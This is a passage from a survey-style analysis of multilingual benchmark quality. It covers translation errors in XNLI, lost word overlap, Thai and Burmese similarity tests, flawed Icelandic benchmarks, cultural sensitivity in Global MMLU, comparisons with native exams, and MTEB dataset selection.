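The English figures alone run from 71% to 90.5%. All of these pairs come from XNLI, so differences between annotators and procedures probably explain most of that range. Comparing a Hindi figure from one study with an English figure from another is therefore unreliable.

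In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, agreement with the English labels is 24 points lower for Hindi than for English, and 30.5 points lower for Urdu. Much of the shortfall must come from the professional translations, because annotators matched far more of the labels when they read Google Translate's versions. With 200 pairs in each sample, chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in either language. If Hindi speakers had a different idea of what follows from what, they should have rejected the labels about as often with either translation. In one Urdu pair, the translator had turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day. The English premise contradicts the hypothesis "It was a relaxing day", but the Urdu one does not, so XNLI marks a model wrong for judging the Urdu pair correctly.

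The better wording of Google's translations brought the Urdu annotators' labels closer to the English ones but only slightly increased the annotators' agreement with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.64 for English, 0.43 for Hindi and 0.37 for Urdu, and the Urdu figure rose to 0.41 with Google's translations. The remaining gap with English could come from faults in Google's Urdu, from different pairs (each language had its own 200) or from the annotators. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that most disputes were about whether a pair was neutral. When a hypothesis added a detail missing from the premise, the more meticulous annotator chose neutral and the more flexible one chose entailment.

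In the Chinese check, annotators labelled 200 XNLI pairs mixed with a control set of 200 pairs written by Chinese speakers. They matched the existing label on 84% of the native pairs and 67% of the translated ones, and called 8.5% of the XNLI pairs irrelevant. The same people judged both sets in the same language, so a Chinese way of drawing inferences can't explain the difference. The comparison favours the native pairs somewhat, because their labels came from an earlier round of relabelling, whereas each XNLI label reflects one author's intention.

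A mismatch doesn't always mean that translation changed the relation. *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, includes RTE, a machine-translated entailment dataset. One native speaker relabelled 100 of its training pairs and disagreed with 11 labels. A second annotator attributed six of the disagreements to the first annotator's mistakes, three to labels that were probably already wrong in English, and two to translation. In one of those two, the Slovak text implied that police had made an arrest in New York, when only the robbery had happened there. If the proportions were similar in XNLI, translation would explain few of the mismatches in a language with good translations. They can't be similar for Hindi, where changing the translation recovered 13.5 points.

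### How separate translation removes shared words

Translators can also lower a model's score without making a mistake. Conneau and colleagues had premises and hypotheses translated separately, so that no translator could add context from the premise to the hypothesis. But a word that appears in both English sentences may then be translated as two different words.

The French version of the premise "You don't have to stay there" is "Vous n'avez pas à rester là". The table shows how many words in each hypothesis also appear in the premise.

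| Label | English hypothesis | Shared words | French hypothesis | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | You can leave. | 1 of 3 | Tu peux partir. | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | You can go home if you want to. | 3 of 8 | Vous pouvez rentrer à la maison si vous le souhaitez. | 3 of 10 |
| Contradiction | You need to stay in that exact spot! | 3 of 8 | Vous devez rester à cet endroit précis! | 3 of 7 |

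In the first row, "you" becomes the formal or plural *vous* in the premise and the informal *tu* in the hypothesis. Each translation is correct by itself. A French reader might find the switch odd but would probably still accept that the person can leave. A model may not accept this, because models trained on English pairs learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and these two sentences no longer share any.

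Artetxe and colleagues found the effect on a larger scale by counting XLM-R's predictions. Exactly a third of XNLI pairs are entailments. After training on English pairs, the model predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but an average of 27.0% in the other languages, where it predicted neutral too often.

They then machine-translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time, so that these pairs also lost shared words, and trained the model on the result. The share of entailment predictions in the other languages rose to 33.1%, and average accuracy on XNLI's development data rose from 81.0% to 83.2%, although the new training data contained no additional pairs and no text in any of the 14 languages. On the final test data, variants of this method with a correction for the frequency of each label beat the previous best results by 2.8 points when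 models were tested directly on the translations. The gain was 4.3 points when the test was first machine-translated back into English, which again translates the two sentences separately.

The most convincing experiment reverses the direction of translation. Artetxe and colleagues had native Spanish speakers write 2,490 new pairs and professionals translate them into English. XLM-R, trained on original English pairs, scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals and 77.5% on the English translations, although models usually do best in English. Training on English pairs that had been translated into Finnish and back raised the English score by 1.3 points and barely changed the Spanish score.

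It is debatable whether translation damages the test or repairs it. A hypothesis doesn't follow from a premise just because they share many words, so the shortcut was arguably a fault in the English data, as Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge. On that view, English scores are too high rather than French ones too low. Either way, the gap between them exaggerates how much ability a model loses when it changes language. Training on back-translated text also has mixed effects. RoBERTa, an English-only model, improved from 64.9% to 80.6% on a test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on opposites such as "hot" and "cold".

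### How much of the gap between languages comes from translation?

To estimate the combined effect of mistakes and lost words, Agrawal and colleagues tested XLM-R on two translations of XNLI's English test pairs into each language, one by professionals and one by Google. The model had trained on English and scored 89.3% on the English test.

| Language | Professional translation | Google Translate | Difference |
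|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 85.9 | +1.1 |
| French | 83.5 | 85.3 | +1.8 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 82.1 | +4.9 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 77.3 | +4.6 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 81.8 | +7.8 |
| Average of 14 languages | 79.9 | 83.6 | +3.7 |

Replacing the Urdu translation closes half of the 15.3-point gap with English, even though the model, the language and the underlying pairs stay the same. The original scores were therefore a poor measure of how well XLM-R understands Urdu.

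Some of the improvement may come from the shortcut rather than better Urdu. Machine translation tends to be more literal, and one system is more likely than two translators to translate a repeated English word the same way both times. Fewer errors must also explain some of the improvement, since Urdu readers recovered more of the labels from Google's version too.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the true average gap between English and the other languages may be only 2.7 points. However, they estimated this by translating the pairs into each language and back into English, so the model read only English. The estimate reflects the effect of a round trip through Google Translate and is weak evidence of how well the model reads Urdu. In the table above, where the model does read each language, the average gap falls from 9.4 points to 5.7.

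### Thai and Burmese similarity scores in SEA-BED

Entailment labels are categories, so one mistranslated word can make a label false. Similarity scores are less sensitive to translation errors, because a clumsy phrase may only move a pair slightly up or down the ranking. For *SEA-BED*, a benchmark of 169 datasets in ten Southeast Asian languages, Ponwitayarat, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared machine and human translations of English similarity tests, including STSBenchmark, STS22 and SemRel2024. The table gives the correlation with the gold scores, times 100, for seven of the 17 models.

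| Model | English | Burmese, machine | Burmese, human | Thai, machine | Thai, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 82.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| bge-m3 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
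| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 81.2 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| voyage-3 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

Across the 17 models, scores on the two Burmese versions differ by 1.5 points on average, and scores on the two Thai versions by 0.6. Ponwitayarat and colleagues attribute the larger Burmese gap to weaker machine translation, and show Google output with Thai characters in the middle of Burmese text. They conclude that people should create the tests for languages like Burmese.

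However, ten models scored higher on the human Burmese text and seven scored higher on the machine version, so human translation did not make the test consistently easier or harder. It did change the ranking, moving Qwen3-Embedding-8B from sixth place to first and bge-multilingual-gemma2 from second to fifth. The top six models have similar scores on both versions, so small changes in wording are enough to reorder them.

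The paper is inconsistent about whether the human versions were fresh translations or corrected machine output. One passage describes people verifying Google's translations, but the appendix describes three Thai speakers and one Burmese speaker, all students, translating from English. The Thai scores suggest correction, because nine of the 17 models score within 0.1 points on both versions, and independent translations would rarely produce such close results. However, voyage-3's scores differ by 3.8 points, which nearly identical texts would not explain. That difference also contradicts the paper's statement that all the Thai differences are below 2 points. If the human text does start from Google's, the comparison measures the value of editing and probably understates how far an independent translation would differ.

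The translators' instructions may also have affected the scores. Ponwitayarat and colleagues asked them to use everyday language and gender-neutral subjects, because Thai and Burmese can mark the speaker's gender. If translators applied the gender instruction literally, "A man is cooking" and "A woman is cooking" would become identical but keep the score given to the two different English sentences. At least one published Thai pair keeps the word for "man", so the translators did not always apply it literally.

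The machine and human versions both keep the English scores. In one pair, one sentence describes somebody on a baseball team and the other describes somebody playing basketball on a team. The gold score is 2.4 out of 5 in English, Thai and Burmese. Burmese readers might give the pair a 1 because the sports differ, or a 3 because both people belong to a team, but neither rating would affect the comparison because both versions would still be scored against 2.4. The experiment therefore tests wording and doesn't show whether Thai or Burmese readers would judge the pairs as English speakers did.

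### Rankings on datasets made by software

Ponwitayarat and colleagues also split their whole benchmark into human-made and software-generated datasets. They report that the ranking of the top five models becomes unstable on the software-generated ones. The scores below are averages over the ten languages, with each model's rank among the five in brackets.

| Model | Made by people | Generated by software |
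|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 77.7 (1) | 73.41 (2) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.6 (2) | 73.00 (3) |
| bge-m3 | 75.3 (3) | 69.6 (5) |
| multilingual-e5-large | 74.3 (4) | 70.2 (4) |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 73.4 (5) | 73.43 (1) |

The last model rises from fifth to first, and its score in Tetum, a language of East Timor, rises from 31 to 99, but the human-made and generated datasets contain different items. The human-made Tetum data only test whether models can match sentences with their translations. The generated data include a task on which nearly every model scores above 90, and which Ponwitayarat and colleagues say resembles simple language detection.

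Tetum does not explain the whole change, since bge-multilingual-gemma2 still comes second on the generated data when Tetum is left out. The mix of tasks might explain it. On the human-made datasets, averaging by task instead of by language moves bge-m3 from third to fifth and bge-multilingual-gemma2 from fifth to third, so rankings can shift this much without any generated data. To show that machine generation causes instability, researchers would need human-made and generated versions of the same test, or at least a measure of how much the ranking changes between two random halves of the human-made datasets.

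### Flawed items in Icelandic benchmarks

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) judged the quality of tests by reading their items, which is more direct than using model scores. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, examined samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks and marked each item as valid, flawed (for example, in spelling or grammar) or severely flawed. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reading or grammar rather than similarity, but their builders used the same translation methods.

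| Benchmark | How it was made | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | machine translation | 250 | almost all severely flawed, none valid |
| MMLU | machine translation | 28 | under 10% valid |
| ARC, version used by EuroEval | machine translation | 112 | 37% severely flawed, 20% valid |
| ARC, version used by Miðeind | machine translation, localised | 112 | 7% severely flawed, 55% valid |
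| MultiWikiQA | language model, from Wikipedia | 250 | under half valid |
| WinoGrande | human translation, localised | 109 | none severely flawed |

A language model also wrote the questions in another benchmark, IcelandicQA, but people checked and corrected them, and the items were much better than MultiWikiQA's. So human checking may matter as much as whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

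The contrast partly reflects how the categories are defined. "Severely flawed" covers wrong answers but also any item that is clearly or poorly machine-translated, even if a reader could still work out the answer. Ingimundarson and colleagues recognise that a model might still answer such an item correctly. The raters also disagreed about severity. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22 for HellaSwag, because no item was valid and raters could differ only on how flawed each one was. Finding no severe flaws in 109 WinoGrande items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

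The label "human translation" is not always reliable either. The paper on Belebele, a reading test in many languages, says that no machine translation was used, but in one Icelandic question whose answer options are places, the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some translators used software anyway, and reviewers suspected the same of the Hausa sentences in Flores.

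### What newer translation pipelines can fix

Machine translations of the same test can differ greatly in quality. The two Icelandic versions of ARC have severe flaws in 37% and 7% of their items. Many older machine translations were made with systems that translated each piece of text without its context. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) used language models to translate each question together with its answer options. They translated four popular benchmarks into eight languages, including Ukrainian, Turkish and Greek.

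In their most thorough method, a model writes several translations of an item and then ranks them. Models tend to favour the candidate they read first, so the ranking is repeated until every candidate has appeared once in every position. The model then corrects the winning translation. In another method, which needs less computation, the model combines the best parts of all the candidates into one translation.

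A model that translates the whole test item together can avoid an error that is hard to avoid when the parts are translated separately. Suppose a test asks who was tired in "Ana didn't drive Mihai home because ___ was tired". English gives no grammatical clue, but the Romanian word for "tired" is *obosit* for a man and *obosită* for a woman, so an ordinary translation reveals the answer. A model given the question along with the sentence can choose a construction that doesn't. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that their translations did better than existing ones, both in automatic comparisons with reference translations and when judged by a language model. The judging model may miss the same errors as the translating model. A count of flaws by native linguists, like the Icelandic one, would be a more direct test.

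The same approach would help with XNLI, where a translator who saw both sentences would not use *vous* in one and *tu* in the other. But it would also bring back the risk that Conneau and colleagues wanted to avoid. If a hypothesis is ambiguous in English and the premise makes its meaning clear, a translator who has read both may write that meaning into the hypothesis and turn a doubtful pair into an easy one.

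Automatic checks on the result also need care. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) reversed short English statements by adding or removing a "not", then translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong, and proving this doesn't require a native speaker. In Swahili, three open translation models gave identical output for 63, 113 and 67 of 710 such pairs. One model translated both "refrigerator does cause ham_to_cook" and its negation as the same negative sentence.

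Wang and Hu then scored each translation against its English source, setting a pass mark that at least 90% of human Flores translations would meet. In 78 of the 113 pairs where a statement and its opposite had the same Swahili translation, the embedding model LaBSE passed that translation for both. A stricter check, which translated the Swahili back into English and tested for entailment in both directions, passed only 3 of the 113. The translation models date from 2022 and 2023, so these failure rates do not describe the best current systems, and the strange wording of the statements probably contributed. When they replaced the underscores with spaces, identical outputs in the affected pairs fell from 63 to 31, though they had also changed a technical setting between the two runs. The embedding check is likely to remain weak even with better translators, because changing "does" to "does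 not" leaves most of a sentence's meaning in place.

Even a perfect translation would preserve labels that were wrong in English, like the three in the Slovak sample. It would also preserve the habits of the English-speaking crowdworkers, many of whom wrote contradictions by adding "no", "not" or "never". Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of at least one of those words was among the two strongest clues to contradiction in every XNLI language. A model can rely on that clue in Thai without using the premise.

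Even the best translator has to settle some points that English leaves open, such as whether "you" is formal. A perfect translation still keeps the original topics, which affects whether translated exams can predict results on exams first written in the target language. It also keeps the judgements of people who read the English sentences. Conneau and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that XNLI cannot capture cultural differences because it is a translation.

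## Global MMLU and native exams, and when a translated test can stand in for a native one

The tests in this section measure knowledge of subjects such as law, medicine and history, not understanding of sentence meaning. They are included because researchers use them to rank general language models, and because they offer the strongest evidence on how translation and culture affect rankings. In several languages, researchers can compare a translated exam with one written locally for local people.

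Translated tests are usually based on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US history. The Swedish translation still requires knowledge of American law.

### Which questions depend on culture?

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 questions from each MMLU subject, 2,850 in all, to find out how much of the benchmark depends on such knowledge. About 200 annotators read the questions in English and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people judged each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if the majority vote was that it required any of the three. The other questions are called neutral below.

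The annotators found 792 sensitive questions, or 28%. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, while North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%. The researchers then copied the labels to translations in 41 languages, as the SIB-200 team did with topic labels. A good score on the sensitive questions in Hindi therefore mostly shows that a model knows about the United States and Europe, and reveals little about its knowledge of India.

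The sensitive and neutral questions also cover different subjects.

| Subject area | Share of sensitive questions | Share of neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Other | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Business | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 2.4% | 16.1% |

A model that is good at history and weak at mathematics will do better on the culturally sensitive questions even if it has no special grasp of culture.

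### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models with 7 billion parameters or more. In each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions, then on the sensitive and neutral ones separately. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the neutral ones. Twelve models changed rank on the sensitive questions in Chinese, but only two did in Lithuanian.

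Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings. But the neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. Scores on the sensitive questions, the other 28%, are noisier because there are fewer of them. The different mix of subjects would also change some models' ranks.

A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, removes the differences in size and subject between the sensitive and neutral sets. It has 200 questions of each kind per language, drawn in equal numbers from each subject. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full set but lower on them in Lite. The higher scores in the full set therefore came from the subjects, since models did better in the humanities than in science and medicine.

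Singh and colleagues report that the sensitive questions still change the model rankings more in Lite, but the rank changes they list don't show this consistently. In Hindi, for example, three of the seven models changed rank on the neutral questions and none did on the sensitive ones. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone can reorder models with similar scores.

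### Seven comparisons with native tests

Global MMLU compares parts of one translated exam. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared DeepL machine translations of MMLU with tests first written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 open models, with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, on both kinds of test.

The native tests vary in source and format. Skolprov combines Sweden's university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists. Exam-ET contains Estonian school exams, DanishCitizenTest contains the official tests for citizenship and residence, and NRK-Quiz contains quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. One Estonian and one Lithuanian set come from INCLUDE, a multilingual collection of local exam questions. SwedishFacts contains questions about Swedish people and events, and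 is the only native test where the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

The first step was to compare how the two tests ranked the models. Kendall's tau, the pair-counting measure from NeuCLIR, ranged from 0.89 for Skolprov to 0.51 for SwedishFacts. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, about 22 of those pairs changed order for Skolprov and about 100 for SwedishFacts.

A high tau is not enough to show that the translated test measures the same thing, however. A model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with 0.4 billion on nearly any exam. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score adds anything once a model's size and command of the language are known. For each native test, they fitted two equations across the 29 models:

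1. native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
2. native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele, in the same language as the native test. Fitting the equations means finding the values of a, b, c and d that bring their predictions as close as possible to the actual native scores. R² is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation explains. The increase in R² from the first equation to the second measures how much knowing the translated score improves the predictions.

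For Skolprov, the first equation explained 0.856 of the variation and the second explained 0.984. The translated score therefore accounted for 0.128 of the 0.144 that the first equation left unexplained, or 89%. The table gives the same calculation for every test. GPT-5.2 estimated the shares of sensitive questions.

| Native test | Sensitive questions | Tau | R² from size and reading | Gain from translated MMLU | Share of remainder explained |
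|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% |

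The last column is needed because the gain alone can mislead. SwedishFacts has a larger gain than Exam-ET only because size and reading left much more unexplained for SwedishFacts.

An extra predictor always raises R² a little, even if it is irrelevant. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether each gain was larger than chance would produce. They also refitted the equations on 5,000 random resamples of the models, and again after removing each of the 17 model families in turn. The first four tests in the table passed every check. The Estonian INCLUDE set and DanishCitizenTest showed gains in the full sample, but these were no longer significant when certain families were left out. Thellmann and colleagues class SwedishFacts as a null result.

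Skolprov's strong result makes sense because most of its questions are in fields that MMLU also covers. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from the medical licensing exams and 125 from a mathematics and physics test. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its content overlaps with the native one. The share of culturally sensitive questions is a less reliable predictor. NRK-Quiz passed every check with 86% sensitive questions, while the Estonian INCLUDE set failed at least one with only 17%. The Estonian set has only 224 questions, though, so noise in the native scores may have hidden part of the relationship between the two tests.

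Even with a tau of 0.89, a translated test can misidentify the best model. Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU had the same top five models, but only one model was in the top three on both. Someone choosing a single model for Swedish medical questions would still want to use the native exam.

The controls for general strength are also incomplete, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in quality and a reading test won't capture all of the difference. Thellmann and colleagues therefore added each model's score on the original English MMLU as a third control. Translated MMLU still added significant information for six of the seven tests, including DanishCitizenTest, so its scores reflect more than how well a model does on MMLU in English.

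### The null result for SwedishFacts

Skolprov and SwedishFacts give the cleanest contrast in the study, because the models, the language, the reading test and the translated MMLU are the same for both. Poor Swedish translation therefore can't explain why the translated score predicts Skolprov results so well and SwedishFacts results so badly. The remaining explanations are that SwedishFacts asks about local matters that MMLU doesn't cover, and that its questions are open-ended.

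Format could matter a lot. A model can pick the right option by elimination without being able to name the answer unprompted. It may also know the answer but phrase it in a way the scoring software rejects. Thellmann and colleagues say their design can't separate format from content. They note that DanishCitizenTest, which is multiple-choice and almost entirely about Denmark, also had a weak result, and that SwedishFacts lies near the trend for the six multiple-choice tests. However, that trend is weak evidence because it rests on only six points and was not statistically significant. Testing models on the same Swedish facts in both formats would show how much format matters.

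SwedishFacts and translated MMLU could still be related despite the null result. Their correlation was 0.23 after controlling for size and reading, but with 29 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.56. The top of that range is close to the value for the Estonian INCLUDE set. When English MMLU was added as a control, the main test was still not significant (p = 0.09), but the resampled estimates were mostly positive.

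### Do annotators agree on what is culturally sensitive?

Thellmann and colleagues also had three professional annotators, all native speakers, label each of 100 native questions per language as culturally sensitive or neutral.

| Language | Sensitive by majority | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 22 of 100 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Swedish | 59 of 100 | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
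| Lithuanian | 66 of 100 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | 75 of 100 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Danish | 97 of 100 | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The Danish annotators were unanimous about cultural sensitivity more often than the Swedish or Lithuanian ones, but their kappa is low because one label dominates, as with Ana and Ben's yes answers. Of the 300 Danish ratings, 277 were "sensitive", so two annotators would agree 85.8% of the time by chance, and they actually agreed only slightly more often, 89.3% of the time. Kappa is high in Estonian because annotators agreed 94% of the time, well above the roughly 65% expected by chance.

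The Danish kappa does reflect one real weakness. The published counts imply that 18 questions got a neutral label from at least one annotator, but only two got it from all three. The annotators agreed that the citizenship test is about Denmark, but not on which few questions are exceptions, so their labels would be a poor basis for choosing a neutral comparison group.

These results don't show a difference between Danes and Estonians, because each language had its own questions and its own three annotators. The Estonian questions came largely from school exams, where a chemistry problem is plainly neutral. The Norwegian questions are more likely to have been hard to classify, since they had the lowest share of unanimous answers and the lowest AC1. Quiz questions about general culture may be harder to classify than questions about chemistry or the Danish parliament, but the three Norwegian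 annotators may also have had different standards from one another.

Borderline cases were common in Global MMLU too. Thellmann and colleagues re-examined the annotators' votes for the Lite version and found 62 questions with a tie between "none" and one kind of special knowledge. Singh and colleagues had counted these questions as sensitive, so these ties account for nearly a third of the 200 sensitive questions in Lite. The proportion may be lower in the full set, because Lite leaves out subjects in which every question had the same label.

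### Do the two studies conflict?

Thellmann and colleagues also ranked their 29 models separately on the sensitive and neutral questions in translated MMLU, using equal numbers of each. Tau between the two rankings was 0.94 in Lithuanian and 0.91 in the other four languages. They call the rankings highly stable, whereas Singh and colleagues emphasise how much rankings changed.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how the two teams report the same kind of result. Singh and colleagues count models that moved, and whenever one model moves up a place, another has to move down. In Lithuanian, one model rose two places and another fell two, so they must have traded places with one model between them. That swap changes the order of 3 of the 91 possible pairs and gives a tau of 0.93. Averaged across languages, Singh and colleagues' figures for the sensitive questions imply that about 4 pairs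 changed order, for a tau of about 0.91.

That average compares the sensitive questions with a full set that includes them. A direct comparison with the neutral questions would probably give a lower value, but the published shifts imply it would still average at least 0.86. The two studies therefore agree fairly closely. Thellmann and colleagues may have found slightly more stability because their models ranged from tiny to very large, and models that are far apart in ability rarely swap ranks. They also didn't test Chinese, for which Singh and colleagues' figures imply a tau of only about 0.8.

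Neither result isolates the effect of culture, because the sensitive questions in both studies come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and some models may have moved because of the subject. Others may have moved by chance. Thellmann and colleagues used 741 questions of each kind in most of the languages they tested, and with that many questions a score near 60% has a standard error of 1.8 points. To detect a cultural effect, researchers would have to compare these shifts with the shifts between random sets of questions on the same subjects.

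Nearly all the culturally neutral questions in the native Swedish set came from Skolprov, a professional exam, and nearly all the culturally sensitive ones came from SwedishFacts, a test of Swedish trivia. Tau between the model rankings on the two groups was only 0.63, but this could reflect the difference between the tests rather than an effect of cultural knowledge.

### Locally written questions in 31 languages

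The native tests above existed before the study, so their subjects and formats differed. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages by the same procedure. The questions came from popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators first rated how local each topic was, and the researchers dropped topics known worldwide, such as YouTube. Two other people checked each question by answering it. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English.

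Eleven models answered half of the questions, and their ranking was the same on the local questions as on the translated English ones. But scores in individual languages changed a great deal. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions in one language and 14 points higher in another. These gaps nearly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.35 points. (The paper defines the direction of the difference in two opposite ways. Only local minus translated fits the published averages and the unchanged ranking.)

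Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions are reasonable for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need improvement. That fits the evidence, although the models' average scores were widely spread, from 2.5% to 34.4%, so many pairs were unlikely to change order on any similar test. The top three were within half a point of each other, and their order could easily have changed by chance.

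The gaps within a language don't measure cultural distance, because the local questions also differ in difficulty. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect this is because the Tagalog questions were less complex.

A second comparison changes only the language of the questions. For example, a model answers a question about a Bengali radio station in Bengali and then in English. For most languages, models did better in the local language than in English, even though they are usually strongest in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eleven models, scored about 6 points higher in the local language on average. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both. So a model may be unable to use knowledge in one language that it can use in another, and an exam translated from English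 has few questions that would reveal such local knowledge.

MultiLoKo, like SwedishFacts, has open-ended answers, and this format caused at least one misleading result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the software couldn't extract its answers, and Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded it from the comparison between languages. If similar problems affected some models on SwedishFacts, they would weaken the correlation between SwedishFacts and a multiple-choice test, whatever the questions were about.

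### Strong models do well everywhere

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, make a stronger case against translation. They reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translated and 13.2% were translated by people. They also compared the rankings of 30 models on several benchmarks with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

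In Chinese, the correlation with users' votes was 0.68 for CMMLU, a collection of questions from real Chinese exams, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for Global MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial because translated ones miss cultural and linguistic nuances.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because it comes from one local benchmark in one language. With only 30 models, the 95% intervals are also wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from 0.1 to 0.7 for translated MMLU. Other translated tests did better than CMMLU. A machine translation of ARC, a set of science questions, reached 0.82 in Chinese, and MGSM, a translated mathematics test, reached 0.86. If translation were the main problem, these tests should have scored low too. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and so survives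 translation better. If so, a test's subject matters at least as much as where it was written.

Thellmann and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues did not control for the models' general ability. Strong models tend to win users' votes and score well on exams, so a test can correlate with votes without measuring anything specific to Chinese. CMMLU may have matched the votes better because it separated strong models from weak ones more clearly. Thellmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor behind scores on different tests. A fairer comparison would measure what each benchmark adds once general ability is known, as the Nordic and Baltic study did.

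Native exams may not be the right standard. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three large open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Across the six versions, scores on INCLUDE correlated at 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test, but at −0.26 with users' ratings. They found that most of one model's mistakes on INCLUDE came from missing or wrong facts and few from misunderstanding the question.

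Six versions are too few to establish that a native exam is unrelated to what users want, since the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The analysis of mistakes is more persuasive. It suggests that translated MMLU predicts native exams well partly because both mainly test factual knowledge. If so, a translated test could be a good substitute for a Lithuanian exam and still be a poor measure of how well a model writes Lithuanian.

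Many languages have no suitable native exam. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public leaderboard covering up to 200 languages, which relies on newly machine-translated MMLU questions for 61 of them. At the time, it tested each model on only ten questions per task and language. A score of 60% on ten questions is uncertain by about 30 points either way, so sampling error can easily be larger than the effects of translation.

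## The MTEB multilingual leaderboard and the stability of its rankings

MTEB's multilingual leaderboard, which Enevoldsen and colleagues introduced with MMTEB, ranks embedding models on about 130 datasets, including SIB-200, MasakhaNEWS, MIRACL, SemRel2024, STS22 and XNLI. Combining many datasets into one score reduces sampling error, but faults in the datasets still affect the scores used for the ranking. Whether they distort the ranking depends on how the leaderboard combines those scores and on whether a fault affects every model equally.

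### How MMTEB chose its datasets

Enevoldsen and colleagues began with 550 datasets. They removed machine-translated ones, those with unclear licences and highly specialised ones such as code-search tests, which left 343. To find datasets that added little information, they used linear regression to predict a model's score on each dataset from its scores on the others. They dropped the most predictable dataset and repeated the process until the correlation between predicted and actual scores was below 0.8 for every remaining dataset. They kept a dataset despite a higher correlation if dropping it would have left a language without a particular type of task, or if the predicted scores were far from the actual ones. This left 131 datasets (the results table gives 132). Where possible, contributors who spoke the languages reviewed the selection, and the team replaced some datasets with better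 ones.

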